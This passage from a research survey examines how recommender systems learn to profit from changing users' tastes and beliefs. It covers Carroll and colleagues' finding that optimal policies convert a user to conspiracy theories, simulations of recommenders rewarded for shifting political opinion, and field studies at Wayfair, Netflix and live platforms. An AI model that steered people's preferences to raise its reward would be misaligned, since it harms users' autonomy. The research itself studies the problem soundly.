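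Even a designer who knows which variable is which may be unable to measure the effects the objective needs. To score a political story, the objective may need the response of a user who has learned that the feed is good but whose taste is what it would have been if she had seen only other news. If the same exposure changes both her belief and her taste, no real user is in that condition. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their method requires when those effects last more than one step. Designers can compute them in a simulator, where they can set each variable separately, or they can add further assumptions.

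In their simulation, which reuses Krueger and colleagues' news service, they treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. All three ways of estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ slowed but did not stop the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept returning to the same topics.

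Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They think this may hold for political preferences, which already withstand many competing influences, but they know of no general way to prove it. It would fail for a user if the articles that most interest her, given her present views, would also radicalize her. A recommender with no incentive to change her would still radicalize her by recommending those articles.

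### Which version of the user decides

Each remedy so far evaluates recommendations against some chosen version of the user, such as the person she was at the start. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine that choice. They replace the single reward function of an ordinary MDP with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state a person could be in, and let the program's actions change that state.

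A reinforcement-learning recommender implicitly maximizes what the paper calls real-time reward, which scores each step as the user evaluates it at that moment. In one of the paper's examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The first two scores cancel out, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. The paper also proves a general version for users with two possible reward functions, where the change is permanent and everything else is deterministic. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user.

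The political feed fits this pattern, with averages of 0.8 and 0.5. But the theorem uses only the numbers, so it applies equally if the user learned something. In the paper's terms, the problem is *normatively ambiguous* because the best policy depends on whether it is judged by her cognitive state before or after exposure.

Judging the recommendations by her final state makes the problem worse, because changing her then carries no penalty. Two political stories would be worth 1.6 by her later evaluation, and the poor first step would no longer lower the total. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful.

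One of their proposals accepts influence only if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If "doing nothing" here means showing other news, which is worth 1.0 to the user both before and after exposure, then showing two political stories fails the test. The stories are worth 1.6 under the user's reward function after exposure, but only 0.6 under the one before. The mixed plans also fail, because they are worth 0.8 under the reward function before exposure.

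That verdict is sensible if her taste would have changed, but strange if she would have learned something, because her preferences before learning it would then be grounds for withholding the information. This happens because the cognitive state includes beliefs. If each version of her were asked what she would want when fully informed, the user who learned something would give politics 0.8 both times and the plan would pass, while the user whose taste changed would still object. The proposal would then work well in this example, but only for someone who could already tell a changed taste from a changed belief.

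### Evidence from live services

In every experiment described here in which a program learned to profit from changing people, the people were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Matthew Sparr, 2022) extends Kasirzadeh and Evans's work to recommenders deliberately rewarded for shifting political opinion. Sparr says his simulations aren't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

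Evidence from real services mostly concerns behaviour. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which 95 percent of customers got the company's recommender and 5 percent got recommendations based on popularity. The recommender led people to search and click more and to buy more often. Better matching of products to customers could explain all of this without any lasting change in the customers.

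*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, estimates that replacing the company's recommender with matrix factorization would reduce engagement by 4 percent, and that replacing it with a popularity ranking would reduce it by 12 percent. It attributes most of the increase in viewing from recommendations to effective targeting, and less to items merely being displayed. This suggests that people don't simply watch whatever is in front of them. But targeting would also look effective if earlier recommendations had shaped the tastes that later ones matched, so this breakdown does not isolate the effect of steering.

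Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Understanding or Manipulation* that a recommender can raise engagement by understanding users' preferences better or by exploiting their limited rationality more effectively. Their benchmark first estimates users' initial preferences, then trains a recommender and lets it interact with them, and finally scores how far it has manipulated them and how far their preferences have shifted. They find that a high click-through rate does not necessarily mean that an algorithm understands what users initially preferred.

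That finding is a good reason not to equate clicks with satisfaction. But the tests use synthetic and real datasets rather than a live service, and they measure against the user's initial preference. Like a budget for preference change, such a score makes no distinction between informing a user and changing their taste.

It is easy to mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a temporary campaign on a live platform, part of a content-moderation effort intended to do social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. The evidence, including a shift in the categories the feed showed and differences between users, suggests that this lasting effect came mainly from the algorithm rather than from persuasion. Users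 behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and kept serving them accordingly. In terms of the value equation, much of the lasting gain came from a better state estimate.

Users also act on what they think the algorithm will do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation (2024)* reports an experiment in which small changes in wording, with no change in the algorithm, had significant effects on behaviour. In survey answers, some people said they chose their clicks to communicate their preferences to the platform, and others said they acted to hurt it. A user may skip a political story she would enjoy because she expects one click to fill her feed with politics. If she clicks more under a new recommender, she may have changed only her view of what clicking leads to. In that case, engagement doesn't measure the same thing under the two algorithms.

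The clearest real case of a company acting on a slow change in its users is Google's decision to show fewer ads on mobile searches. People rather than a learning algorithm made that plan, and the change they wanted probably suited the users too. None of these field studies compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one and measures what each does to its users' tastes and beliefs. A company could start measuring this by adding a post-period like the one in Google's ad experiments and asking both groups what they expect from the feed.
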